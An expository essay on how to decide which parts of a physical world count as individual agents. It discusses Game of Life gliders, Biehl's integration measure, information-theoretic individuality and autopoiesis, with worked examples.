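# What counts as an individual agent in a physical world: individuating embedded agents

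## Why a physical world does not come divided into agents

An agent is something that acts, such as a person, a bacterium swimming towards sugar or a program that plays chess. Decision theory, economics and much of ethics start with a list of agents and study what each one wants or ought to do. Physics supplies no such list. It describes local states that change under laws, and the laws are the same inside a human body as in the air around it. An *embedded agent* is an agent that is part of such a world, made of the same stuff as its surroundings and subject to the same laws. *Individuation* means deciding which parts of the world count as one individual, where that individual ends, and whether something found later is still the same one.

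Biehl's doctoral thesis in artificial life, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), compares volumes of space that contain humans with volumes that don't. The same laws hold in both, yet the volumes without humans are usually far less dangerous. If the laws don't explain the difference, the arrangement of what is inside must, and the question is which arrangements do.

### The agent outside the world

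Most formal work doesn't have to say which part of the world is the agent, because its models start with the agent and environment already separated. In the standard model, at each time step $t$ the agent emits an action $a_t$ and the environment sends back an observation $o_t$. The agent is a rule, or *policy*, $\pi(a_t \mid \text{past})$, which gives the probability of each action given all past actions and observations. The environment is another such rule, for observations. If the agent is a thermostat, its observations are temperatures and its actions are "heater on" and "heater off". Nobody needs to ask whether the screws in the wall belong to the thermostat, because the model defines it only by its policy. But the model can't represent the environment damaging the agent, as would happen if the heater set fire to the thermostat.

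Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, liken this picture to dualism in the philosophy of mind. The agent in its box is immortal, and its computing power does not depend on the world's resources. They remove the separation between agent and environment in two stages. First, they move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then read and rewrite both. The agent proposes its own next policy, and the environment determines what that policy becomes. As a result, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 to exactly that agent and 1 to all others.

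At this stage an outside machine still runs the code, with unlimited time. So in the second stage the environment does the computing too, and the value of an agent becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the law of the world, which may be probabilistic, $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and $u$ is a *utility function*, which gives each history a number measuring how good it is by some goal. The formula no longer contains actions or observations. A designer picks the first state $\pi_1$, up to some maximum length in bits, and the world then runs according to $\rho$.

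Their example is a square of cells in a grid world, containing a small arrangement they call the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at every step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards, and debris from outside can destroy it. The best agent is the starting square whose heart has the longest expected survival. But Orseau and Ring concede that as soon as the square begins to interact with its surroundings, the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear". The heart may leave the original cells entirely. They suggest reading $\pi_t$, after the first steps, as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function depends on, which could be the entire world. They say their framework lets one discuss the question "Who is the agent?", but they leave it open. The candidates include the starting state, the utility function and the weights on the time steps. The formula therefore evaluates an embedded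 agent only after someone has picked out a square, and that person is also part of the world, as Orseau and Ring note of the programmers.

### A glider, step by step

It helps to start with a world simple enough to inspect completely, such as a *cellular automaton*. This is a model world made of cells, each in one of a few states, which all update at each time step by the same local rule. A cell's next state depends only on the cells near it, so there is no action at a distance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* emphasizes. The best-known example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970. Its cells are the squares of an endless grid, and each is ON or OFF and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. An ON cell stays ON if two or three of its neighbours are ON, and otherwise goes OFF. An OFF cell goes ON if exactly three neighbours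 are ON. The philosopher Dennett (1991) points out in *Real Patterns* that these rules are the whole physics of this world, and anyone who knows its state at one moment can work out the next without error.

A *structure* is the states of a finite set of cells at one time step. A *pattern* is the states of a set of cells that may be spread over several time steps. A *history* is the whole sequence of states a world passes through.

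Here is a pattern called a glider, over four steps, with ON cells marked #:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the leftmost cell of the third row turn OFF because each has only one ON neighbour. Two OFF cells turn ON because each has exactly three. By step 4 the glider has its original shape again, one cell further right and one down. Only one cell, the third in the second row, is ON at both step 0 and step 4, and it was OFF at step 3. At step 8, none of the cells that were ON at step 0 are part of the glider.

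The rule of Conway's Game of Life has no term for gliders. Dennett observes that nothing moves at the level of cells, since each cell is a fixed location, but that at the level of gliders, the same glider has travelled southeast. Runestone Academy's *Realism*, a textbook passage on the same example, replies to the objection that this movement is an illusion by arguing that hurricanes are only patterns of air flow, and that people don't keep the same cells over time either.

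In *Ontology in the Game of Life*, Steinhart (2012) tries several definitions of a glider, without taking a side on whether gliders really exist. A glider can't be just a glider-shaped region of the grid, because the region might be empty. Nor can it be five ON cells in the right arrangement, because that structure exists at an instant and gliders last. A numbered sequence of such structures does last, but its order comes from the numbers rather than from anything in the glider. Steinhart therefore links each stage to the next, then requires the linked stages to follow one another in time, and then requires the law of Life to turn each one into its successor. The result is a "space-time worm", a thing stretched out in time and held together by causation. This definition is still too loose because it doesn't require the shapes to follow a regular pattern, as a glider's do, so Steinhart goes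 on to define repeating cycles of shapes, with the glider's cycle having length four.

All of these definitions from the second onwards build the glider out of ON cells only. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, also includes the OFF cells around them. The five ON cells produce the glider's next stage only if every other cell in their neighbourhoods is OFF. Because these OFF cells both affect the ON cells and depend on them, Beer counts them as part of the glider, as a kind of skin. The glider at step 0 has 17 of them, so it consists of 22 cells, compared with five in Steinhart's stage.

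Beer's reason is a good one, but it covers only one step, and over more steps it would also take in cells beyond the skin. Influence in Life travels one cell per step, so over two steps the ring of 24 cells around the skin helps determine what happens inside, and the cells beyond that ring help determine the ring. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul have to track 78 cells to work out what a glider can survive (*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, 2024). Dependence alone sets no limit, so anyone who wants to draw a boundary has to say what kind of dependence counts, and over how long.

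Collisions make it harder to divide the world into separate structures. An *eater* is a small stationary structure that can destroy a glider in four steps. In the account that Dennett quotes, a bridge of ON cells forms between the two, then dies of overcrowding and destroys part of each. The eater repairs itself, but the glider usually can't. This leaves open whether the bridge, while it lasts, belongs to the eater, the glider or neither. Generalizations about gliders and eaters also have exceptions, because stray debris can interfere, even though the law of Life has none. Biehl points out that many methods identify the important structures separately at each time step and leave someone to match them up. The match is obvious for a lone glider, but when two gliders collide and one comes out, these methods don't determine whether it is either of the old ones. Biehl's remedy is to evaluate patterns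 that already extend over time.

### What an agent would have to be

Few people would call a glider an agent, however well it holds together. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from a deliberately bland description of agency, in which a system does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. The paper draws three conditions from this description. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (*individuality*), be an active source of its interactions with them (*interactional asymmetry*), and regulate those interactions by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail (*normativity*). Planets have no norms in this sense, because they can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

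Their test cases show what each condition rules out. A gas in a container is not an individual, because only the container holds it together. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth serves its needs, but the mother does the warming. A person with the tremors of Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of the movement, but the movement serves no goal. A bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient to feed itself meets all three conditions.

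Asymmetry turns out to be the hardest to pin down. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider energy: perhaps the agent is whatever pays for the movement. But a gliding bird lets the wind pay. Statistical influence fares no better, since apart from a split second at the edge, someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it look much alike to any measure of correlation. They settle on something weaker. Let $S$ be the state of the system and $E$ that of the environment, each changing under the influence of both. How strongly and in what way they affect each other depends on a set of conditions $Q$. An agent can, at least at times, change some of those conditions:

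$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q.$$

The first two equations treat system and environment alike, but in the third, the system's own state shifts the condition $p$ over some interval $T$. The diver's leg muscles do this by ending the contact with the rock, after which the diver falls under gravity.

In the full definition, an individual is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and helps to keep at least one other going, so that any of them would run down alone. An agent is such a network that also adjusts its exchange with its environment in ways that help to maintain the network. Chemical reactions could form such a network, but so could patterns of brain activity or social habits, and several networks might share the same matter. Under this definition, individuality is a precondition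 for the other two conditions, because the activity and the norm must belong to a system. What follows is therefore mainly about individuality, and covers the other two conditions where they bear on it.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, rather than depend on an observer to do so. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If agents were like that, the argument goes, each would need an observer to pick it out, and that observer, being an agent too, would need another observer, without end. This regress is a problem only for someone who holds both that there are definite agents and that observers create all of them. Somebody who doubts that there are definite agents can accept the endless regress, or can say that a physical process may sort the world into groups without anyone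 having first picked out that process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions a similar regress of pattern-detecting observers, proposed by the physicist James Crutchfield.

### Some tools

The proposals for finding individuals borrow from probability theory and the theory of computation. Life is deterministic, so any probability in it must come from outside its rules, usually from a choice of how likely each starting state is. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each cell starts ON or OFF. An OFF cell then has a 56 in 256 chance, about 22%, of turning ON at the next step. If its left neighbour is ON, the chance falls to 21 in 128, about 16%. This second figure is a *conditional probability*, written $P(A \mid B)$, which is the probability of $A$ given $B$.

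*Bayes' theorem* turns such probabilities around. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$,

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

Suppose one patch of grid in a hundred contains a glider, and a crude detector fires on 90% of the patches with gliders and 5% of those without. When it fires, the chance of a glider is $0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495)$, or only about 15%, because patches without gliders are so common.

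*Mutual information* measures in bits how much one thing tells about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y) \log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

If two cells are each ON half the time and always agree, they share one bit. If they agree three times out of four, they share about 0.19 bits, and if they are independent, they share none.

An *intervention* replaces the state of some part of the world with another and lets the law run on from there. One part can carry information about another even when intervening on it does not affect the other. For example, a blinker is a row of three ON cells that flips between horizontal and vertical forever. If two blinkers are far apart and a single coin toss decides whether both start horizontal or both start vertical, looking at one reveals the phase of the other, which is one bit of information. But if an end cell of one blinker is switched off, that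 blinker dies at the next step while the other carries on. Beer uses interventions on a larger scale, trying all $2^{24}$ settings of the ring of 24 cells around a glider.

*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A very short program can produce a thousand digits that go 0101…, while a thousand coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of results. Dennett gives an example between these two, a picture of 900 dots that form black and white bars with a few specks of noise. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes fewer. The exact length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Theorists often use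 it to favour simple hypotheses, giving a hypothesis of complexity $K$ the weight $2^{-K}$, so that ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024.

### Three questions to keep apart

Identifying which regions of the world are individuals takes more than one decision. For the glider, we have to decide its extent (five cells or 22), what counts as its persistence, and what happens in a collision.

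A separate question is whether the answer depends on the *representation*, the choice of variables or cells used to describe the state of the world. Dennett notes that if one cuts the 900 dots into groups of four and rewrites each group as a single symbol, the bars become very hard to spot. He holds that they are still there, because a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds it. But two people can find different patterns in the same data and both do well by betting on them, and Dennett sees no need for either to be wrong. Real patterns may therefore be plentiful and may overlap, so a test that admits all of them can't be used to determine how many things there are.

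A *subject* is an individual that has experiences or interests and so can fare well or badly. One could draw a glider's boundary exactly without learning whether the glider is a subject. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) considers a crowded Life grid in which it is "very unclear" what the agents are, and likewise separates the question of which objects matter ethically from the question of what an object's utility function is. Oesterheld then counts every structure, weighted by the goals that might explain it, so it is possible to assign welfare without first deciding which structures are agents. Most people who want to add up welfare would rather start with a list of individuals, and they will need to know whether a five-cell core and the 22-cell whole around it count as one individual or two.

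## Individuals as patterns whose parts predict each other

Whether a glider's five-cell core and the 22-cell whole are one individual or two depends on what counts as an individual. Biehl's proposed test is that the parts of an individual make one another more likely. An arm is rarely found without a body, so finding an arm raises the chance of finding the rest of a person next to it. The same holds over time, since a living body raises the chance of a living body nearby a minute later. A monkey's leg, by contrast, barely changes the chance of finding a tree trunk. The test doesn't refer to goals or actions, and one asks which individuals act only after it has picked them out.

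The test applies to *multivariate Markov chains*, which are finite worlds of cells where the state of all the cells at one step fixes the probability of each state at the next. The Game of Life on a finite grid is a special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Biehl treats each cell at each step as a separate variable. A glider's whole journey is one pattern, but so is an arbitrary scatter of cells from different steps, and the test has to distinguish them.

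### Scoring a pattern

Let $x$ be a pattern and $\pi$ one way of dividing it into parts $x_b$. *Specific local integration* compares the probability of the whole pattern with the probability it would have if the parts were independent:

$$\mathrm{mi}_\pi(x) = \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{\prod_{b \in \pi} P(x_b)}.$$

A positive score means that the parts occur together more often than independent parts would. But a pattern can score well on one division and badly on another, so Biehl takes the lowest score over all the ways of dividing it into two or more parts:

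$$\iota(x) = \min_{\pi} \, \mathrm{mi}_\pi(x).$$

This quantity is called *complete local integration*, and a pattern is an entity if its value is above zero. The search for the weakest division comes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.

Suppose two cells always agree and each is ON half the time. The pattern "both ON" has probability 0.5, while two independent cells would both be ON with probability 0.25. The score is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit. Two cells can be divided in only one way, so the minimum is also 1 bit and the pair is an entity.

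Suppose a third cell is added that is ON half the time, independently of the others. "All three ON" then has probability 0.25. Splitting off one of the matched cells still gives 1 bit, as does splitting all three apart, but splitting off the third cell gives $\log_2\big(0.25/(0.5 \times 0.5)\big) = 0$. The minimum is now 0, so the trio is not an entity, although the pair inside it still is.

The score is calculated for particular states of the cells. Two cells that agree three times out of four share about 0.19 bits of mutual information, which is an average over their states. The pattern scores 0.58 bits when both are ON and −1 when one is ON and the other OFF, so the same two cells form an entity in some histories and not in others. A common pattern can also score below zero. If two cells are both ON half the time, and exactly one of them is ON the rest of the time, "both ON" scores about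 −0.17 bits, because each cell is slightly less likely to be ON when the other is.

Checking only the divisions into two parts isn't enough, because a pattern can score positively on all of them and negatively on a division into three. Suppose each of three cells is ON half the time, each pair is ON together 22% of the time, and all three are ON together 12% of the time. For every two-way split, the score is positive because 0.12 is greater than $0.5 \times 0.22 = 0.11$. For the three-way split, it is negative because 0.12 is less than $0.5^3 = 0.125$. Biehl includes such splits because a pattern no more probable than it would be if its three parts were independent looks like three things.

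### Two cells that never change

The simplest world in the thesis has two cells and three time steps. Each cell starts ON or OFF with equal probability, independently of the other, and never changes, so there are four equally likely histories. Each history consists of six variables, and there are 203 ways to divide them into groups, including leaving them all together. Biehl finds that 2 of these divisions score 0 bits, 18 score 1, 71 score 2, 78 score 3 and 34 score 4.

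This world is small enough that we can find its entities by hand. Any pattern that includes both cells scores 0 when we separate them, so no entity includes both. A single cell's states at any two or more steps score exactly 1 bit. Each cell therefore gives four entities: its states at steps 0 and 1, at steps 1 and 2, at steps 0 and 2, and at all three steps. Each history then has eight entities, which is too many for a list of individuals to assign welfare to, since most people would count only two things in this world.

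Biehl proves a theorem about the divisions of a whole history that remain once we discard every division with a finer version that scores as low or lower. Every part of a remaining division is either a single variable or an entity, and every entity in that history appears as a part of at least one remaining division.

The theorem can be interpreted in terms of codes. An efficient code gives an event of probability $P$ a code word of $-\log_2 P$ bits. The score of a division is the number of extra bits needed to encode the history as though its parts were independent. The entities are then the parts one would use to describe one particular history briefly, in terms of as many separate things as possible. Biehl speculates that people may have divided up the world in a similar way, because our own history matters more to us than histories that never happened, and because a description in separate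 parts is quicker to learn. The language of physics might be closer to a code that is short on average over all possible histories.

The theorem also suggests shortening the list by keeping only the entities in the lowest-scoring divisions that remain, an option Biehl mentions but leaves for later. This works well in the two-cell world, where the lowest score is 0 and the finest division with that score has two parts, each of them one cell over all three steps. But an undivided history always scores 0, so if every division into two or more parts scored above 0, the rule would leave only one individual, the entire history.

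### What a definition has to allow

Biehl argues for looking for individuals among patterns on the grounds that a definition of individuals must not rule out anything that some agent does. If some agent is green, a definition on which all individuals are blue must be wrong. The definition has to allow green individuals, but it doesn't have to make every individual green.

Gliders and more lifelike structures in simulated chemistry suggest three requirements. Individuals may have parts, both in space and in time (*compositionality*). They may move from cell to cell, or exchange the matter they consist of, as living cells do with their molecules (*degree of freedom traversal*). They may also differ from one history to another, either in the states of their cells or in which cells they occupy (*counterfactual variation*). We can't rerun the real world to check for counterfactual variation, but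 Biehl gives the example of two identical aquariums with a different fish in each. The laws of physics suggest that the fish in one could have been in the same place in the other.

Standard models of agents fail the third requirement. They represent the agent by a fixed set of variables, such as its memory $M_t$ at each step $t$. Such a set can have many members, and it can have different members at each step, so it could follow a glider along its path. But it is the same set in every history. In a history where the glider starts somewhere else, the set still marks the old path, which may now contain nothing but OFF cells. A pattern doesn't have this problem, because it includes the states and simply fails to occur in that history. (The second requirement depends partly on labels, as Biehl admits, since one could rename the cells at each step so that a lone glider stays put.)

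These requirements rule out fixed sets of variables, but complete local integration is not the only criterion that meets them. One could even count every pattern as an individual, including half a glider together with half a distant block. Biehl therefore uses the term *entity set* for any collection of patterns someone chooses to count as individuals, and defines action and perception for any such set, so someone who rejects the integration test can keep the rest of the framework. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, mention Beer's way of identifying gliders as another source of entity sets.

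### Acting in a world that leaves no choice

Action is a problem for this approach because the law of the world already determines what happens, or at least how probable it is, and a pattern can't add anything to that. Worse, an entity is a pattern that already includes its whole future, so it has no options left.

Biehl avoids this problem by asking when people call something an action. On this view, an action is an event whose source the observer can't see or can't understand, and some events are like that for every possible observer in the world. People once took lightning for an act of Zeus, and they stopped as they came to understand the mechanism. Brains are still too complicated and too well hidden for anyone to understand like this. Biehl thinks that if we could, what they do would seem no more like action to us than an apple falling to the ground.

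In the formal definition, an entity $x$ acts at step $t$ if there is another entity $y$, in another possible history, that meets three conditions:

- At step $t$, $x$ and $y$ occupy the same cells.
- At step $t$, all the other cells are in the same states in both histories.
- At step $t+1$, $x$ and $y$ differ, either in their states or in the cells they occupy.

Nothing outside the entity at step $t$ could then reveal which of the two continuations will follow. Biehl and Polani point out that this holds even for outside observers who could tell $x$ and $y$ apart earlier. Such an observer is in the same state in both histories at step $t$, so it must have forgotten the difference.

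A glider can act in this sense. If we swap the states of the OFF cell in the middle of the three-by-three square and the ON cell just below it in the glider drawn at step 0 above, we get another glider. It occupies the same 22 cells but moves northeast instead of southeast. If both gliders count as entities, each is performing an action, because no cell outside the 22 determines which way the glider will go.

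Under this definition, even a cell that never changes can act. In one history of the two-cell world, both cells are ON. In another, the first is OFF and the second is ON. The first cell's surroundings are the same in both histories but its state at the next step differs, so it counts as acting at every step by staying as it is. Biehl calls the definition deliberately weak and reports that one of the actions in the small worlds seems to call its motivation into question. A definition of goal pursuit might exclude such cases, but the thesis doesn't contain one.

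Pure chance is less of a problem. A completely random event is also unpredictable from outside, though few people would call it an action. If an event is independent of everything else, splitting it off from a pattern gives a score of 0, so it can't belong to any larger entity that passes the integration test. Biehl and Polani leave excluding such events to the choice of entity set, or to a future account of goals.

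For models with a fixed agent and environment, the definition agrees with an earlier measure. The physicist Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed measuring how free an agent is from control by its environment with the *conditional entropy* $H(M_{t+1} \mid E_t)$, the uncertainty about the agent's next state that remains when the environment's current state is known. Biehl shows that this quantity is above zero exactly when the agent has some action open to it at $t$. It is 1 bit for the unchanging cell, so the older measure has the same weakness.

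### Perception, and why overlap spoils it

Biehl counts every influence of the surroundings on an individual as perception. Suppose an agent is in a given state and its surroundings can be in one of three states. If all three give the same probabilities for the agent's next state, the agent perceives nothing. If two give the same probabilities and the third gives different ones, the agent has two possible perceptions and can't distinguish those two states. If all three give different probabilities, it has three possible perceptions.

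Applying this to entities requires a set of possible next stages, but an entity contains only one. So Biehl collects all the entities that are identical to a given entity up to step $t$ and still exist at $t+1$, and groups them by what they are like at $t+1$. Biehl then finds the probability of each group given each possible state of the surroundings. States of the surroundings that give the same probabilities count as the same perception.

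This works only if the continuations exclude one another, and those of overlapping entities don't. Imagine two cells that always agree and never change, both of them ON. One entity consists of the first cell at steps 0 and 1. Another consists of the first cell at step 0 and both cells at step 1. They share a past and have different continuations, but both occur in the same history. Given that past, each continuation has probability 1, so the probabilities add up to 2.

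The remedy would be *non-interpenetration*, Biehl's name for a rule that two different entities with the same past never occur in one history. This is weaker than a ban on all overlap, under which an animal and one of its cells couldn't both be individuals. It also allows cell division, where one entity becomes two separate patches. But the entities that pass the integration test break even this rule. One can still choose a subset whose members exclude one another. There are usually several such subsets, though, and what an entity perceives depends on which is chosen.

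Biehl tries this out in the two-cell world and in a second world, where the cells mostly keep their states but a little noise makes every other transition possible. These worlds contain entities that meet all three requirements, though some are counterintuitive. Some actions differ in states and others in the cells occupied, and one entity acts and perceives at the same step. The entities generally overlap, and two different choices of subset give slightly different probabilities for the same entity's next stage. The perceptions are therefore not yet the facts about the world alone that Biehl wanted.

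### Individuals as carriers of information

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, approach the question from biology. They want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find the individuals there without knowing in advance what life looks like. In their view, an individual is something that carries information from its past into its future. They don't start from replication, as biologists often do, because most worker ants don't reproduce, and neither does the colony as a whole, although it persists and adapts. A virus can't copy itself without its host's machinery. Krakauer and colleagues therefore allow individuality to come in degrees, and individuals to contain other individuals.

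They divide a set of measurements into a system $S$ and an environment $E$. The states of both at step $n$ help to predict the system's next state $S_{n+1}$, and the question is which of them should get the credit. This matters because the two often contain the same information. Their measures use *conditional mutual information*, written $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, which is how much $Y$ tells about $X$ when one already knows $Z$:

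$$A^* = I(S_{n+1};S_n), \qquad A = I(S_{n+1};S_n \mid E_n),$$

$$nC = I(S_{n+1};E_n \mid S_n), \qquad \mathrm{NTIC} = A^* - A = I(S_{n+1};E_n) - nC.$$

The first two measure autonomy. $A^*$ counts everything the system's present state predicts about its next one. $A$ counts only what the system's present state adds to what can be predicted from the environment. $nC$, or non-closure, is the new information that flows in from the environment. When it is zero, the system is *informationally closed*, meaning that it already contains all the information the environment could provide about its next state. NTIC, or non-trivial informational closure, is high when the system needs no new information from the environment because it already contains information about the environment.

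Three one-cell systems show how far apart the measures can be. The figures are in bits, and every cell is ON half the time.

| System | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes, and is unrelated to its environment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always matches an environment that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips whenever a random cell outside it is ON | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The matching cell is as autonomous as the unrelated one when measured by $A^*$, and has no autonomy when measured by $A$. Both figures are correct, because the statistics are the same whether the cell remembers its own state or copies its environment at every step. Krakauer and colleagues say that closure doesn't require causal independence. To tell the two cases apart, we would have to intervene on the environment and see whether the cell's state changes with it.

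They suggest that an organism will have a high $A$, while a colony or community will have a high NTIC because of its complex "synergistic" relationship with its environment. But their own formulas give a negative NTIC for the standard example of synergy (the third cell in the table), in which the system and environment together predict everything but neither predicts anything alone.

Krakauer and colleagues look for an individual's boundary by starting with a small system and adding variables one at a time. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the new variable probably belongs to the individual. If autonomy doesn't rise, the variable is part of the environment. They prove that neither $A^*$ nor $A$ can fall as the system grows, so the highest value alone can't mark the boundary, and one must find where the values stop rising.

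They expect the gains to stop at the right boundary. Adding an animal's metabolism to its motor system should help to predict what the animal does, while adding another animal's limb shouldn't. This is plausible if the first animal remains the thing being predicted, but the formula for the enlarged system also includes how well the new limb predicts its own future. Two unrelated cells that never change have an $A^*$ of 2 bits together and 1 bit each alone, so a rule based on autonomy alone would merge them. Non-closure doesn't support the merger, because it was already zero. Biehl's test gives the pair a score of 0 and so rejects it, which makes it the better test on this point.

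Biehl also objects that this approach represents an individual by the same set of variables in every history, so it fails the requirement of counterfactual variation. The set may change from step to step, but it can't depend on where the individual went. Krakauer and colleagues, however, designed their measures for data such as the firing rates of neurons or the numbers of organisms in a population. They concede that someone has to choose the variables and the time scale, and that the regularities may not show up over very short or very long times. They hope the procedure itself will reveal which choices were good.

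### Where the probabilities come from

Both approaches need a probability distribution over histories. Krakauer and colleagues would estimate one from repeated measurements. Biehl derives one from the law of the world and a distribution over starting states. In both small worlds, every starting state is equally likely, so that the distribution over histories covers everything the law can produce.

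The choice of starting distribution strongly affects what counts as an entity. If the starting state of a deterministic world such as Life is known for certain, every pattern that occurs has probability 1, and so does each of its parts. All the scores are then $\log_2 1 = 0$, so the world contains no entities, even if gliders are crossing it. More generally, a cell whose state is certain can't belong to any entity, because splitting it off gives a score of 0. So the integration test can find individuals in a history only if someone specifies how likely the alternative histories were.

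The distribution can also join things that have no influence on each other. In the earlier example of two distant blinkers, a single coin toss sets their shared phase. Each blinker has a cell that is at its left end when the blinker is horizontal. The pattern in which both of these cells are ON has probability 0.5 and scores 1 bit, so the two cells form an entity, although neither blinker affects the other. With a separate coin toss for each blinker, the score is 0, even though the law of Life is the same. Exact copies with a common origin raise the same difficulty, however far apart they are. Requiring independent starting states would remove this example, but it would add a further assumption about which comparisons matter, and real things do have common origins.

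Even when the distribution is known, nobody can compute the answer except for very small worlds. There are 203 ways to divide six variables into groups and about $5 \times 10^{115}$ ways to divide a hundred. Biehl's theorem about whole histories helps a little by removing the need to score every smaller pattern separately. For six two-state variables, it reduces the number of scores from 27,508 to 12,992, but the number still grows faster than exponentially. A seven-by-seven grid of Life over three steps has 147 variables, and a straightforward calculation would begin by listing the probabilities of $2^{147}$ histories, or about $10^{44}$.

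Biehl concludes that proofs will be more useful here than simulations, and the thesis contains some symmetry results that could help with them. The thesis does not establish that a glider passes the test. Biehl says only that if gliders are entities of this kind, the approach could show which of them survive a collision. The case for the test therefore rests on the intuition about arms and bodies and on two worlds with two cells each, one of which already has too many entities.

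Soap bubbles fit the intuition as well as bodies do. Half a soap bubble exists for a split second, while a whole one can last for minutes, so each part makes the rest much more likely. Biehl accepts the example, which came from a colleague, Eric Smith, and replies that not every entity is an agent, because an agent must also act, perceive and pursue goals. That is a fair reply for a theory of individuals in general, but the score depends only on how often the parts occur together. It therefore doesn't distinguish a bubble, which is held together by surface tension, from a bacterium, which keeps rebuilding its own membrane.

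## Individuals as systems that maintain their own boundary

A bacterium keeps rebuilding its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that do the rebuilding. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela took this loop to be what makes something alive, and called it *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components needed to keep the network going. These components also form a boundary that sets the system apart in space. Varela, Maturana and Uribe presented the idea in *Autopoiesis* (1974), with a computer model of a minimal autopoietic system.

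If this is right, a cell's own chemistry sets its boundary, so no observer has to. The cell can also replace all its molecules and remain the same individual, as long as the network of reactions continues. The definition deliberately leaves out reproduction, since an individual must exist before it can be copied.

This account also leaves open several questions on which its supporters disagree. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, lists whether the boundary has to be physical, whether the system can extend beyond it, whether the network must produce every one of its components, and whether the organization can change over time. We need to answer these questions to decide whether a snail's shell or the sugar a cell has just absorbed belongs to the individual. Gaul blames much of the disagreement on vague terms, and suggests settling what "process" and "boundary" mean in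 a world simple enough to define them exactly.

Maturana and Varela themselves thought that individuals depend on observers for their existence. As *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* explains, they held that a thing becomes a unit when a community of observers distinguishes it in language. They then tried to explain observers as autopoietic living systems. This is close to the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to avoid, except that Maturana and Varela accepted the circularity and tried to make it informative.

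### How closure fixes a border

Randall Beer applied the idea to the Game of Life in two papers, the one on the glider's cognitive domain and *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015). Beer treats the law of Life as a kind of chemistry. A *process* is a three-by-three block of cells together with the state its central cell takes at the next step under that law. The four kinds of process keep a cell ON, keep it OFF, turn it ON or turn it OFF. One process *enables* another if the cell it sets is among the nine that the other uses at the next step.

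Beer calls a network of processes *closed* if the same processes, linked in the same way, recur. A lone blinker is an example. The middle cell of a horizontal blinker has two ON neighbours and stays ON. The two end cells have one each and turn OFF. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each and turn ON, which makes the blinker vertical. In the next step the same processes occur, rotated by 90 degrees, and return the blinker to its original state.

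The recurrence requires the ON cells and, as with the glider earlier, the OFF cells touching them, so these cells determine the border. The three standard examples have the following sizes.

| Pattern | ON cells | OFF cells included | Total | Steps until it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block (a two-by-two square) | 4 | 12 | 16 | 1 |
| Blinker | 3 | 12 | 15 | 2 |
| Glider | 5 | 17 | 22 | 4 |

Some neighbours of the OFF cells at the edge lie outside the pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't determine what those cells do next. Beer calls the process centred on such a cell *partial*, meaning that it stands for a class of complete processes. With partial processes included, Beer and colleagues find that the glider's network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Of these processes, 32 enable nothing further in the network, and they belong to cells that the glider leaves behind as it moves.

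An algorithm can also recover the glider's shape from the list of links alone, without any information about where the cells are. Each process specifies the relative positions of its nine cells, and the algorithm fits these pieces together to produce the 16 forms that a glider can take at any place on the grid. This is the best evidence that the organization determines the border, at least for someone who already has the glider's network.

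To get the network, one first needs a glider. Gaul admits in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata* that one can't recognize a block in an arbitrary crowded grid without having seen one recur somewhere. If neighbours destroyed every block as soon as it formed, nobody could discover that blocks are closed. So people learn what a block is from undisturbed blocks, then look for the same arrangement elsewhere.

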